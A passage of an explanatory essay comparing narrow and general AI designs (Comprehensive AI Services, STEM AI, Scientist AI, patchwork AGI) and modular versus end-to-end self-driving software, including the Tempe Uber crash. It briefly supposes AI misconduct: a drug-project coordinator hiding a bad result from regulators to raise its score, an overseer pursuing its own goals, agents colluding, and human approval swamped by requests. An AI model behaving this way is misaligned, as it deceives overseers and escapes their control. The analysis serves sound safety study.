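"MDL" stands for minimum description length. If L(s) is the length of a complete description of system s, the first step is to search for the s that minimises L(s) while still passing a set of learning tests. Storing facts makes the description longer, so minimising its length should exclude them. For example, a system that can learn Chinese from lessons doesn't need to store a Chinese dictionary. It also couldn't work out the dictionary by reasoning alone, because reasoning can't reveal which sound means "water". The same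 holds for history, most of biology, and any specific plan about the outside world.

This design restricts knowledge and memory. The small learner is general only in its capacity to learn, and the specialists made from it need not be general. Drexler's worked example is an engineering system. One program chats and sketches with the customer but does no engineering. Another turns the conversation into a formal physical specification, which is all the engineering programs receive. Those programs generate designs, test them in simulation and keep a catalogue of good ones.

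The proposal assumes that the strong system carries out the first step honestly. Drexler responds that developers could return to an earlier saved version, from before the system became dangerous, and redo its development in a more controlled way. He also admits that it can be hard to tell what a specialist might infer from its lessons or from the jobs themselves. Most importantly, he concedes that specialists joined together could have abilities that are, in effect, unconstrained. He describes circuit design and strategic planning as points on one continuum of means-ends reasoning.

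### STEM AI and Scientist AI

Evan Hubinger described "STEM AI" in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it was not modelling anything else, especially people. The model could still be very broad within science. Hubinger reasoned that a system with no model of people would be much worse at deceiving them.

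A training set free of information about people would be hard to produce because people write science for other people. Physics textbooks include warnings about common mistakes, which reveal how readers get confused, and computer code contains jokes and complaints. STEM AI would also do little to prevent misuse, since knowledge of chemistry includes the chemistry of nerve agents. And it couldn't do many useful jobs, such as teaching or negotiating.

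Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The system can know about anything, including people, but has no goals in the world. One part generates possible explanations of the data and gives each a probability. Another answers questions by averaging over those explanations, so its answers reflect its uncertainty about which explanation is correct. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

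Scientist AI is more restricted than Karnofsky's tool, which works out the best action and leaves a person to carry it out. Scientist AI is supposed only to estimate what is true or likely. One proposed use is as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another AI's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if that chance is too high. But a user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI which step would be most likely to achieve some aim, and take each step. The user and the model would then form an agent together, so an operator would have to control the questions as well as the model.

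### Humanist superintelligence

In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, published *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay calling for very capable systems that address particular problems, stay within limits and tend to be specific to one domain. He announced a Microsoft team to build them, with medicine as a leading example.

Before Suleyman's essay on "humanist superintelligence", Microsoft's diagnostic program, MAI-DxO, had solved about 85 per cent of a set of difficult published cases, against about 20 per cent for doctors working without colleagues or reference books. MAI-DxO is a narrow use of general models, because it has general language models play the members of a panel of physicians. A model that Microsoft released in 2026 is much more literally specialised, since it only transcribes speech. The essay also promised an AI companion for everyone, which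 would have to handle almost any subject. "Humanist superintelligence" therefore seems closer to a statement of product policy than to a technical design.

| Design | What it restricts | How | What stays general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Execution | A person decides whether to act | Knowledge and planning |
| Comprehensive AI Services | The task and duration of each part | Many bounded services | The whole collection, and the knowledge of some parts |
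| Distilled specialists | Knowledge and memory | Minimal learners, audited lessons, restarts | The initial capacity to learn |
| STEM AI | Knowledge of people | Selected training data and internal inspection | Science and engineering |
| Scientist AI | Goals and actions | Training only to explain and predict | Knowledge of the world |
| Humanist superintelligence | Domain and autonomy | Company policy and product design | Often the underlying models |

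### Do narrow parts stay safe when combined?

A system made of safe parts is not necessarily safe. For example, one program might be able to read a hospital's patient records but not send anything, while another can send email but has no access to the records. Neither program can leak a diagnosis on its own, but they can if someone connects them.

Combining specialised systems also makes testing harder. A company with 20 services needs 20 sets of tests to check each one separately. If a job can pass through any five in sequence, with repeats allowed, there are 20^5 = 3.2 million possible sequences. Most would be useless and nobody would run them, but testing each service separately provides little evidence about how the rest would behave.

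In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) agrees with Drexler that AI services will probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. But he thinks Drexler's model faces a dilemma, because more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

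Ngo argues in part that many tasks do not divide neatly among specialised services. While writing his critique of Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it as he went. It isn't clear which service would hold that impression, or how it would pass it on to a service that writes essays. The system could learn its own way to divide the work, but people might not understand the division. The word "service" would then mean very little, since one could also call each lobe of a human brain a service, and the combination would still be a person with goals.

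Ngo also expects unified systems to be more efficient, since people reuse the same mental faculties for most of what they do. Language models largely support this view, because developers usually find it easier to adapt one to a job than to build a separate system. Drexler's argument that putting general ability into one agent would add complexity for no clear benefit looks much weaker than it did in 2019. Driving software provides a better test of whether learned systems also outperform systems that engineers divide into parts by hand in the physical world.

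The most serious difficulty is the service that coordinates the others. It would need a broad understanding of the world to combine them for unfamiliar tasks, and it might need to work over very long periods to carry out and monitor complex plans. Ngo points out that if such an overseer had goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Drexler would presumably split the overseer into bounded services too. Ngo anticipates this and says the real disagreement would then be about how well the divided version could compete.

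Drexler and Ngo also differ on whether people would stay in charge. Drexler expects senior decision-makers to hand over tactical control, where speed matters, but to keep strategic choices, where they have time to compare options and a lot to lose. Ngo replies that once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, there is no reason to have one. Whether people stay in charge probably depends on the organisation. A health ministry has legal reasons to keep a named person responsible, while a small trading firm has few. By Ngo's account, Drexler agrees that a consolidated system with an unbounded goal, such as maximising shareholder value, would be dangerous.

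Ngo still thinks that a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent. His criticism is mostly that a service-based system would be hard to build and would not last.

### General ability from many limited agents

Drexler presents combined services as a safer route to general ability. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite his model as a precedent but treat a similar process as a hazard. They worry that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of them generally intelligent. Safety tests that examine one model at a time could miss it.

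A group of specialised agents could, for example, produce a financial report. Agent A takes the request and sends Agent B to find news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, and Agent D writes and runs code to find trends. Agent A then combines the results. None of these agents could produce the report alone. If agents could find and hire one another for thousands of different jobs, the network might eventually do most of what people can do.

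A network of specialised agents could become generally capable without anyone intending it. Tomašev and colleagues expect economic incentives to encourage this, since a cheap specialist is often good enough and the best general model costs too much for most tasks. Shared standards that let agents exchange messages and use each other's tools make it easier to connect them. The change could be slow, as skills accumulate, or sudden, if someone introduces a much better program for assigning tasks. The network might not need a central coordinator. People could also be part of it, doing narrow jobs such as physical work while the agents set the objectives.

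There might be no clear moment when a patchwork of specialised agents becomes a general system. Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They propose many safeguards, including automatic halts when activity spikes, a verified legal owner for every agent, and barriers between groups. For instance, an agent that runs code would have to go through a slow, monitored gateway to reach one that handles data.

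These proposals show that the same structure can help with control. Messages between agents are easier to record than what happens inside one large network, and Tomašev and colleagues think a multi-agent system may be easier to govern than a single AGI. But Drexler's system of mutual criticism needs independent parts, and a critic built on the same base model as the agent it checks may miss that agent's errors. Even separate systems may coordinate without communicating. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high just by observing the market.

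The patchwork hypothesis is an argument about the future without experimental evidence, and producing a financial report, as the agents in the example do, falls far short of general intelligence. The hypothesis also applies much better to some collections of systems than to others. The agents in the example search, read and write code, and in practice most such agents run on general language models with different tools and instructions. A hundred programs like AlphaFold, connected in any order, could not negotiate a contract. A collection lacks an ability only if no chain of its parts can supply it, so a developer who relies on narrowness has to restrict the connections as well as the parts.

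### Running a drug-discovery project

Medical research is a useful test because people often cite it as a goal too broad to hand to an AI. Drexler quotes a draft paper on value learning, which warns that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on, because nothing in the goal rules that out. He replies that nobody needs to treat medical research as one task. It already consists of many jobs, and ethics rules and regulators require human oversight.

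Suppose a company wants a pill for a kidney disease and gives as much of the project as it can to narrow services.

| Stage | What a narrow service can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Search papers and genetic data for relevant proteins | Deciding which evidence to believe and whether the project is worth the money |
| Design molecules | Predict the protein's shape and generate 10,000 candidates | Very little |
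| Choose 20 to make | Predict potency, toxicity and cost | Deciding how much toxicity to accept |
| Test them | Run the experiments and measure the results | Explaining results that conflict |
| Run a trial | Calculate how many patients it needs | Deciding what risks to ask of patients and when to stop |

One number can express the judgement about toxicity, but someone has to choose it. Let the score of a molecule be its potency minus λ times its toxicity. Molecule A has potency 9 and toxicity 4, and molecule B has potency 7 and toxicity 1. If λ is 0.5, A scores 7 and B scores 6.5. If λ is 1, A scores 5 and B scores 6. The order changes at λ = 2/3. Chemists cannot determine from chemistry whether λ should be above or below 2/3, because that depends on how ill the patients are and what other treatments they have.

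Unexpected results make further planning necessary. Say the toxicity service passed molecule B, but B kills liver cells in one laboratory and leaves them unharmed in another. The prediction may be wrong, the sample may be contaminated, or the molecule may break down in storage. A separate service could investigate each possibility, but deciding which to investigate first takes some knowledge of chemistry, laboratory practice, statistics and the budget.

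Each of the other designs would help with part of this. A STEM AI could suggest why B breaks down, but it would be a poor guide to a trial in which patients forget their pills or drop out. A Scientist AI could estimate the danger. It might give a 70 per cent probability to an explanation under which 40 per cent of patients would suffer liver damage, and a 30 per cent probability to one under which 2 per cent would. A patient's overall risk would then be 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 29 per cent. A tool AI could rank the possible next steps, but someone would still have to choose one, pay for it and deal with the result.

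The company could write a fixed script for the coordination, but the script would fail at the first event its author had not foreseen. It could employ a human project manager, which would keep the services narrow but limit the project to her pace. Or it could give the job to a general model. That model would have broad knowledge, a project lasting years, and access to money, laboratories and every other service, which is very close to the overseer that worries Ngo. If the company scored the model on getting the drug approved, keeping the bad liver result from the regulator would raise its score.

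The company could limit such a coordinator by giving it one week's work at a time, letting it keep notes only in a file that staff read, and requiring a person to approve every purchase and experiment. Drexler suggests that other AI services could describe each proposal's consequences for people and predict which proposals people would object to, so that reviewers look at those first. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that human approval would be enough, because a capable system could produce more requests than people can check. A reviewer working a 40-hour week has two hours for each proposal if there are 20, but only 72 seconds if there are 2,000, in which case the coordinator is in practice making the decisions.

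## What happened when driving software was divided into narrow modules?

Self-driving cars are one of the few products in which engineers have tried to do a broad, difficult job with a set of narrow programs. For years, most developers built modular systems, which split driving into stages, each with one task and an output that a person could read. The alternative is an end-to-end system, a single trained model that maps raw input, such as camera images, directly to actions, such as steering and braking. Both kinds of system only drive the car, so a passenger might not notice the difference.

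The leading companies have since moved towards fewer, broader models, largely because narrow modules lost information needed for good driving when passing results to one another. The companies still disagree about whether to keep any boundaries between modules.

### The classic pipeline

The traditional design follows much the same steps as the earlier example of a car approaching a woman at the kerb. The sensors are cameras, radar (which measures distance with radio waves) and lidar (which measures it with laser light). Perception software turns their measurements into a list of lanes and objects, with each object's class, position and speed. Prediction and planning software work from that list, and control software converts the plan into steering, acceleration and braking.

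Engineers used machine learning mostly in the perception stage. Nobody can write a rule that picks out every pedestrian from a grid of pixels, so they trained neural networks to do it. They could write rules for how the car should respond, such as stopping at a red light or giving way, so they decided those responses in advance. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Alex Kendall, who runs the British self-driving company Wayve, has described the classical method as breaking the problem into components and largely engineering them by hand.

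The main practical advantage is that engineers can find faults. If a car brakes on an empty road, they can check the object list for that moment. Either perception reported an obstacle that wasn't there, or it reported an empty road and the planner braked unnecessarily. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), Waymo researchers who developed a rival approach, accept in *EMMA* that the modular design makes it easier to debug and improve individual parts.

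### Why separate parts can need less data

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, two researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, also made a mathematical argument for dividing the task. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016) compares how many examples each design needs when failures must be extremely rare. "Semantic abstraction" is their term for building a system from parts whose outputs have a clear meaning, such as "vehicle ahead".

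Let ε be the highest failure rate the developer will accept. Checking a finished end-to-end system takes on the order of 1/ε examples, for the same reason that Kalra and Paddock's test cars would have to cover so many miles. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect training the system to take several orders of magnitude more.

In a modular system, some accidents require several things to go wrong at once. For example, a car with separate camera, radar and lidar detectors might hit a vehicle only if all three miss it. Call these events z₁, z₂ and z₃. If each is approximately independent of the earlier ones, meaning that the earlier misses raise its probability by a factor of at most c, then

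P(all three) ≤ c³ × P(z₁) × P(z₂) × P(z₃)

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that each event has a one-in-a-million probability and set c at 1.1, so the chance of all three happening together is at most about 1.3 in 10^18. An end-to-end system would need on the order of 10^18 examples to support the same claim. By their formula, about 16 million examples without a miss by any detector would be enough to bound all three miss rates at roughly one in a million, with 95 per cent confidence. Adding a fourth detector would multiply the end-to-end requirement by about a million but barely change the modular requirement, so end-to-end training can need exponentially more examples as the number of detectors grows.

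The result depends heavily on the value of c. Thick fog could blind the camera and the lidar together. If the lidar misses one in ten of the vehicles that the camera misses, instead of one in a million, c for that pair is 100,000. The chance that both miss a vehicle is then one in 10 million instead of one in a trillion. Measuring c is also hard because it requires observing joint failures, the rare events that the method was supposed to save developers from counting.

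Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua make the more modest assumption that perception is no more likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than one elsewhere in the image. This is plausible because dangerous vehicles are usually close and look large, and unusual vehicles appear more often at the roadside than directly ahead.

Their method multiplies probabilities only where one part can make up for another's failure. Where any of several parts can cause a crash alone, it adds them, and the bound for the whole system is a sum over its sub-modules. The bound also includes a term for crashes that happen even though every sub-module worked. They assume this term is close to zero and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example of what could cause such a crash. But the term would also have to cover any situation that engineers forgot when they divided up the task, and there is no obvious reason for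 the probability of those crashes to be close to zero.

### A rule that engineers can check

Once software has turned a scene into objects with positions and speeds, engineers can write exact rules about those objects. The best-known set of rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed RSS for any automated car, regardless of how its maker builds the rest of the software.

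Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a fatality rate of one per billion hours of driving, about a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. Showing this through test driving would take roughly 30 billion miles, so they looked for other evidence for perception and planning separately. Developers can test perception on recordings, because what a car's sensors record depends only slightly on how it drives. Planning can't be tested this way, because other drivers react to the car, and for this part Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof of safety.

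RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. These include not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly, and taking care where visibility is limited. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here v_r is the rear car's speed and v_f is the front car's. The rear car takes time ρ to react, during which it might accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. The first three terms give the distance the rear car might cover before it stops, and the last gives the distance the front car covers. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

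Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the values to regulators, so the figures here are only illustrative. Let both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8, all three in metres per second squared. Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres

| Response time | Hardest braking by the front car | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 8 m/s² | 29 metres |
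| 1.5 seconds | 8 m/s² | 60 metres |
| 0.5 seconds | Unlimited (it stops instantly) | 54 metres |

The proof that a car following this rule never hits the one in front works by induction. It starts with a car that has not yet moved, and so has not hit anyone. If the gap later shrinks to the minimum, the car must respond within time ρ and then brake at a rate of at least b. The formula makes the minimum gap long enough to prevent a collision before the gap becomes safe again or the car stops. The same reasoning applies the next time the gap shrinks. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later gave a formal proof of this rule, along with one for cars approaching each other in the same lane.

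A car can also apply the rule to each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest result. Ten vehicles then require ten calculations, which avoids the exponential growth in combinations that makes testing difficult.

None of this is possible with a model that only converts pixels into steering commands, because it doesn't output a value for v_f. A developer could run a separate detector beside the model and apply RSS to the detector's output, but that would bring back part of the modular design.

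RSS aims only to ensure that the car never causes a crash, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop someone else from driving into it. The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B. Raising B makes this less likely but lengthens the gap, and a car that leaves very long gaps disrupts traffic. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, adds that the required responses can hurt comfort and fuel efficiency.

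Most importantly, the proof covers only planning and assumes that the output of perception is correct. If the detector misses a motorcycle, the planner cannot check the car's distance from it.

### What is lost between modules

A planner in a modular system can use only what the perception software passes on. If the format has fields only for class, position and speed, a pedestrian becomes "pedestrian, 12 metres, walking". The camera may have recorded her looking at her phone and a dog pulling her towards the road, but the format has no fields for those details, so the planner doesn't receive them. Hwang and colleagues argue that engineers often define these formats with particular scenarios in mind, so the modules may struggle to adapt to new environments.

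Electric scooters are an example. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, explain that many detection datasets contain no scooter riders because nobody foresaw them, so a detector would generally label riders as pedestrians. Prediction software might then expect a rider to move at walking pace. In two seconds a person walks about 3 metres, while a scooter at 25 kilometres an hour covers 14. The detector's mistake looks small, since there is a person standing upright in that position, but the predicted path is badly wrong.

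Errors can also build up from one stage to the next. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a standard weakness of the modular design. If perception, prediction and planning each handled 99 per cent of difficult scenes correctly and their errors were independent, all three would be right in about 97 per cent of those scenes.

Discarding information isn't always harmful. In *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving*, Behl, Chitta and colleagues (2020) trained one network to label each part of a camera image and another to drive from the labels alone. They tested the result in a simulated town that neither network had seen in training. Given perfect labels, the driving network did slightly better with six classes (road, lane marking, vehicle, pedestrian, green light and red light) than with fourteen, which included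 buildings and vegetation. It failed often with five classes.

The best-known comparison in their paper used labels from a trained network and varied the amount of human labelling time required. Fourteen classes, which would have taken people about 7,500 hours to label, gave a success rate of 50 per cent. Six classes with rougher labels, which would have taken about 50 hours, gave 58 per cent. The simplified images also produced more consistent results than end-to-end driving when the researchers repeated the training with different random starting points.

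A narrow interface can therefore help a learned driver by removing distractions, provided that it keeps everything relevant. Performance dropped sharply when the classes were cut from six to five, which suggests that there may be little room for error. Choosing the right classes was also much easier for a simulator, where the researchers could rerun the test with a different list, than it would be for a real city.

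### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo XC90 with lidar, radar, cameras and Uber's own driving software. The US National Transportation Safety Board obtained the software's records and published a detailed timeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

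Radar detected her in time, 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
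| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to objects in the class "other" and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions.

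The woman was walking steadily towards the car's lane. A record of her positions would have shown this however the software classified her, but the software erased that record each time it reclassified her. It could sometimes predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only by continuously tracking someone it had classified as a pedestrian.

The car then lost most of the remaining time to a rule written by Uber's engineers, who worried that false alarms would make it brake violently for no reason. The rule made the car wait one second whenever avoiding a collision seemed to require very hard braking, so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. The wait began 1.2 seconds before impact, at 43 miles an hour, and the car covered about 19 metres during it. By the end of the wait, the car could no longer stop in time. Uber had also programmed it not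 to brake at full force merely to reduce the severity of a crash, so it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown.

The delay shows how an unreliable module can make the next one worse. The designers made the planner wait because they justifiably distrusted the perception module.

The death had causes besides the software's faults. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The agency also criticised Uber's safety culture, including its poor supervision of operators.

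The argument from redundant sensors has a weakness. Lidar, radar and cameras all fed into the same classification and prediction software, so having three kinds of sensor gave no protection against a fault in that software. Uber's cars had already travelled that route about 50,000 times without exposing the problem.

The modular design did make the faults easier to find and correct. Investigators could read each classification, and Uber could change the rules responsible. Uber changed the software to keep an object's position history when its classification changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and it removed the one-second wait. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and braked in time. An end-to-end model would not have produced a list of classifications to inspect, and engineers could not have fixed it by deleting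 one rule.

A much narrower system might also have saved her. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its own software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. These simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber had disabled the system because its radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies and because the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems after the crash.

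### From written rules to learned driving

Researchers had tried the end-to-end approach long before Tempe. Xu and colleagues trace it from ALVINN, a small neural network from the 1980s, to Nvidia's DAVE-2 in 2016. These networks produced control commands directly and performed poorly in rare situations and unfamiliar places.

Later researchers kept distinct stages for perception, prediction and planning but trained them together. In a traditional pipeline, engineers train the detector separately to label objects accurately, and the training may reward it as much for detecting a parked car far behind as for detecting a child in front. Joint training also adjusts the detector to reduce errors in the final path, so it becomes most accurate where accuracy affects driving.

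Tesla went further and, according to Understanding AI, replaced its old code with an end-to-end system a couple of years before December 2025. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said the company had used a modular approach because it was much easier to debug, but had found it very difficult to write human values into code.

By "values", Elluswamy seems to mean the many small judgements that drivers make. For example, if traffic cones block a lane, the only way past may be on the wrong side of the road. A rule against crossing the line would leave the car stuck, so the rule has to allow it and specify how much risk from oncoming traffic is acceptable and how long to wait first. Fallen branches, delivery vans and people directing traffic by hand raise similar problems. A network can learn how human drivers usually handle such cases, although it may also copy their bad habits.

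### EMMA and the value of general knowledge

Hwang and colleagues at Waymo built a research model called EMMA to test whether a general-purpose model can learn to drive. They further trained a small version of Gemini, Google's multimodal language model, on driving data. EMMA takes video from cameras around the car, the car's recent positions, and a command such as "turn left". It writes the car's future positions as text, and can also list objects or describe the road layout. It uses no lidar, radar or detailed map.

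On one internal test, the best version predicted the car's position five seconds ahead with an average error of 0.54 metres. The stronger of two specialised models had an error of 0.63 metres, even though it received lidar-based object data.

Another comparison in the paper comes closer to measuring the effect of generality. On nuScenes, a public dataset, EMMA had an average error of 0.37 metres when the researchers started from random weights and 0.32 metres when they started from Gemini's. Broad training on text and images therefore reduced the error on a narrow task by about 14 per cent.

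That is weaker evidence than it looks. A far simpler network that relies on the car's own recent motion scored 0.35 metres on the same test, which suggests that a model can do well on it with little understanding of the scene. Both tests also compare predictions with recorded driving. The other road users in a recording cannot react, so a low error does not show that a car would be safe.

Training one model on several driving tasks gave mixed results. Detection improved by 5.5 per cent and road-layout estimation by 2.4 per cent. Planning improved by 1.4 per cent, but the standard deviation was 2.8 points, so that gain could easily be chance.

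EMMA's handling of rare objects is better evidence for breadth. In one example, it slowed down for a squirrel, although nobody had trained it to detect squirrels. Uber's 2018 software could classify objects only as vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or other.

EMMA can also explain its driving decisions, but the explanations may not help a safety engineer much. The researchers trained it to describe the scene, name the important objects and state a decision such as "keep my current low speed" before giving a path. This improved planning by 6.7 per cent, but they found no significant difference in quality when the model gave the path before the explanation. The explanation therefore seems to help mainly during training, and the path may not depend on it. In a modular system, by contrast, the planner gets information about other vehicles only from the object list, so an engineer can read the list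 to see what the planner received.

Hwang and colleagues did not present EMMA as ready for the road. It could not combine camera images with lidar or radar, it needed more computing power than conventional models, and proper testing would have required expensive simulation.

### Waymo's mixed design

In December 2025, Waymo described the software in its commercial cars in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. It has three main learned parts:

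- A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data. It outputs explicit objects along with embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns for itself.
- A vision-language model, trained using Gemini and then on Waymo's driving data, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, it can signal that the car should take another route.
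- A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path for the car.

A separate validation layer then checks the proposed path before the car follows it.

The embeddings are meant to keep information that would otherwise be lost. Engineers no longer have to list everything about a pedestrian that might matter, because training determines what the encoder passes on. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that no fixed list of variables is enough for good driving. The explicit objects remain so that the validation layer and the engineers have something definite to check.

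This design makes the usual labels confusing. Waymo trains the network end to end, using errors in the final path to adjust all three parts. But as Waymo's Drago Anguelov points out, "end to end" describes a way of training, and a system trained this way can still have modules. The term can also mean a single model that maps raw input directly to actions, which Waymo's cars do not use.

Waymo's cars are not made of wholly narrow parts either, since one part derives from Gemini. That complicates the Singapore researchers' judgement that self-driving cars pose a negligible loss-of-control risk. Waymo trains smaller "student" models to imitate its large ones and puts only the students in its cars. It does not report how much of Gemini's general ability they retain. Their output clearly remains narrow, though. Whatever the vision-language model retains about chemistry or politics, it only sends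 signals to a program that proposes paths, and another program can reject those paths.

### The dispute over pure end-to-end driving

In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, Waymo regards the many small modules of early self-driving software as "modular spaghetti" that becomes impossible to maintain at scale. It now prefers fewer, larger models, but argues that the decisions of a single model that turns pixels into steering commands are hard to understand. It also finds vision-language models too slow and too poor at judging space to control a car in real time.

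Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, made a stronger claim in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. He said Waymo had found that pure end-to-end systems could not meet its safety bar at its operating scale. Waymo may well be right, since it has more driverless experience than its rivals and has built such a model itself. But neither the interview nor the post includes test results for those systems or any measure of how far short they fell.

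The validation layer is central to Waymo's argument. It checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any that break them. Unlike the simple guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, the layer is itself AI-based, and Waymo says it draws on reinforcement learning. Some of its checks may be as exact as the RSS distance formula, but a learned guard must be shown to work, just like the system it guards.

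Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are pursuing end-to-end networks. Wayve argues that a single network can adapt more easily to new cities and driving conditions. Wayve and Tesla also appeal to the "bitter lesson", which is that simple methods trained on more data and computing power have often beaten designs that rely on human expertise. Language models are the obvious example, and the history of driving software so far mostly fits the pattern too, including Waymo's own move to larger models.

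Developers also disagree about sensors. Tesla relies on cameras, and in 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, called lidar "a fool's errand" and said the sensors were expensive and unnecessary (Fortune, 2025). Waymo says its models see much better with cameras, lidar and radar together. Evidence for lidar isn't evidence for modules, because a company could combine lidar with an end-to-end network.

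Each side has a financial interest in its position. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour a company with years of testing and driverless miles. Tesla and Wayve would benefit from the opposite conclusion, because it would mean newer software can overcome Waymo's lead. Understanding AI notes that Wayve raised $1 billion in 2024 with a similar pitch, and that optimism about self-driving has lifted Tesla's share price.

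Commercial incentives may also lead both sides to exaggerate their differences. Wayve's own diagram of its system includes a "safety expert sub-system", which sounds like a module. Understanding AI suggests that removing the sensor fusion encoder from Waymo's design would leave a system very similar to the ones Tesla and Wayve describe.

Road records cannot yet show which software structure is safer. Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but they differ from Tesla's in sensors, maps and operating areas as well as software structure. Thirumalai himself told Fortune in 2025 that nobody could statistically compare Waymo's system with another company's, because the companies do not publish comparable safety measures.

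## Does limiting where a car may drive itself make it safer?

Waymo and Tesla build their driverless cars differently, but both let them carry passengers only in chosen areas. These limits are part of a car's operational design domain, the conditions in which its maker designed it to drive.

Waymo's cars crash far less often per mile than human drivers in the same cities. It is much less clear how much of the difference is due to the restriction, because the cars also differ from ordinary ones in sensors, software, maintenance and staff. Some of the best evidence comes from Waymo's expansion of where its cars may drive. Its safety record did not get noticeably worse as it added cities, but adding freeways led to two recalls and a state ban.

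### Confined driverless cars and supervised cars

The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from 0 to 5. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, explains the upper levels in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

| Level | What the person does | Where the system works |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Watches the road and is ready to take over at any moment | Wherever the maker allows |
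| 3 | Sits in the driver's seat and takes over when asked | Specified conditions |
| 4 | Nothing | Specified conditions |
| 5 | Nothing | All conditions |

Level 3 cars are very rare and Level 5 cars do not exist yet. Waymo's cars are Level 4, so they must be able to reach a safe stop without human help.

A system can have a higher level of automation than another but a smaller domain. A shuttle that drives itself around one car park could be Level 4. Waymo restricts where its system can drive and gives it full autonomy there. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" works on almost any road, but it is a Level 2 system, and a person is responsible for every decision.

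Human supervision has its own risks. According to IIHS, people's attention fades because watching is monotonous, and many drivers trust the technology too much. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, later identified three more fatal crashes in heavily redacted federal records.

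These counts don't show that supervised driving almost anywhere is more dangerous than driverless driving in a confined area. Far more Teslas than Waymos are on the road, many of the Teslas' miles are on highways, and a system can be on during a crash without causing it. Drivers also correct an unknown number of the software's mistakes, so any crash rate for these cars measures the driver and the software together.

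### The insurance institute's study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024. It left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time.

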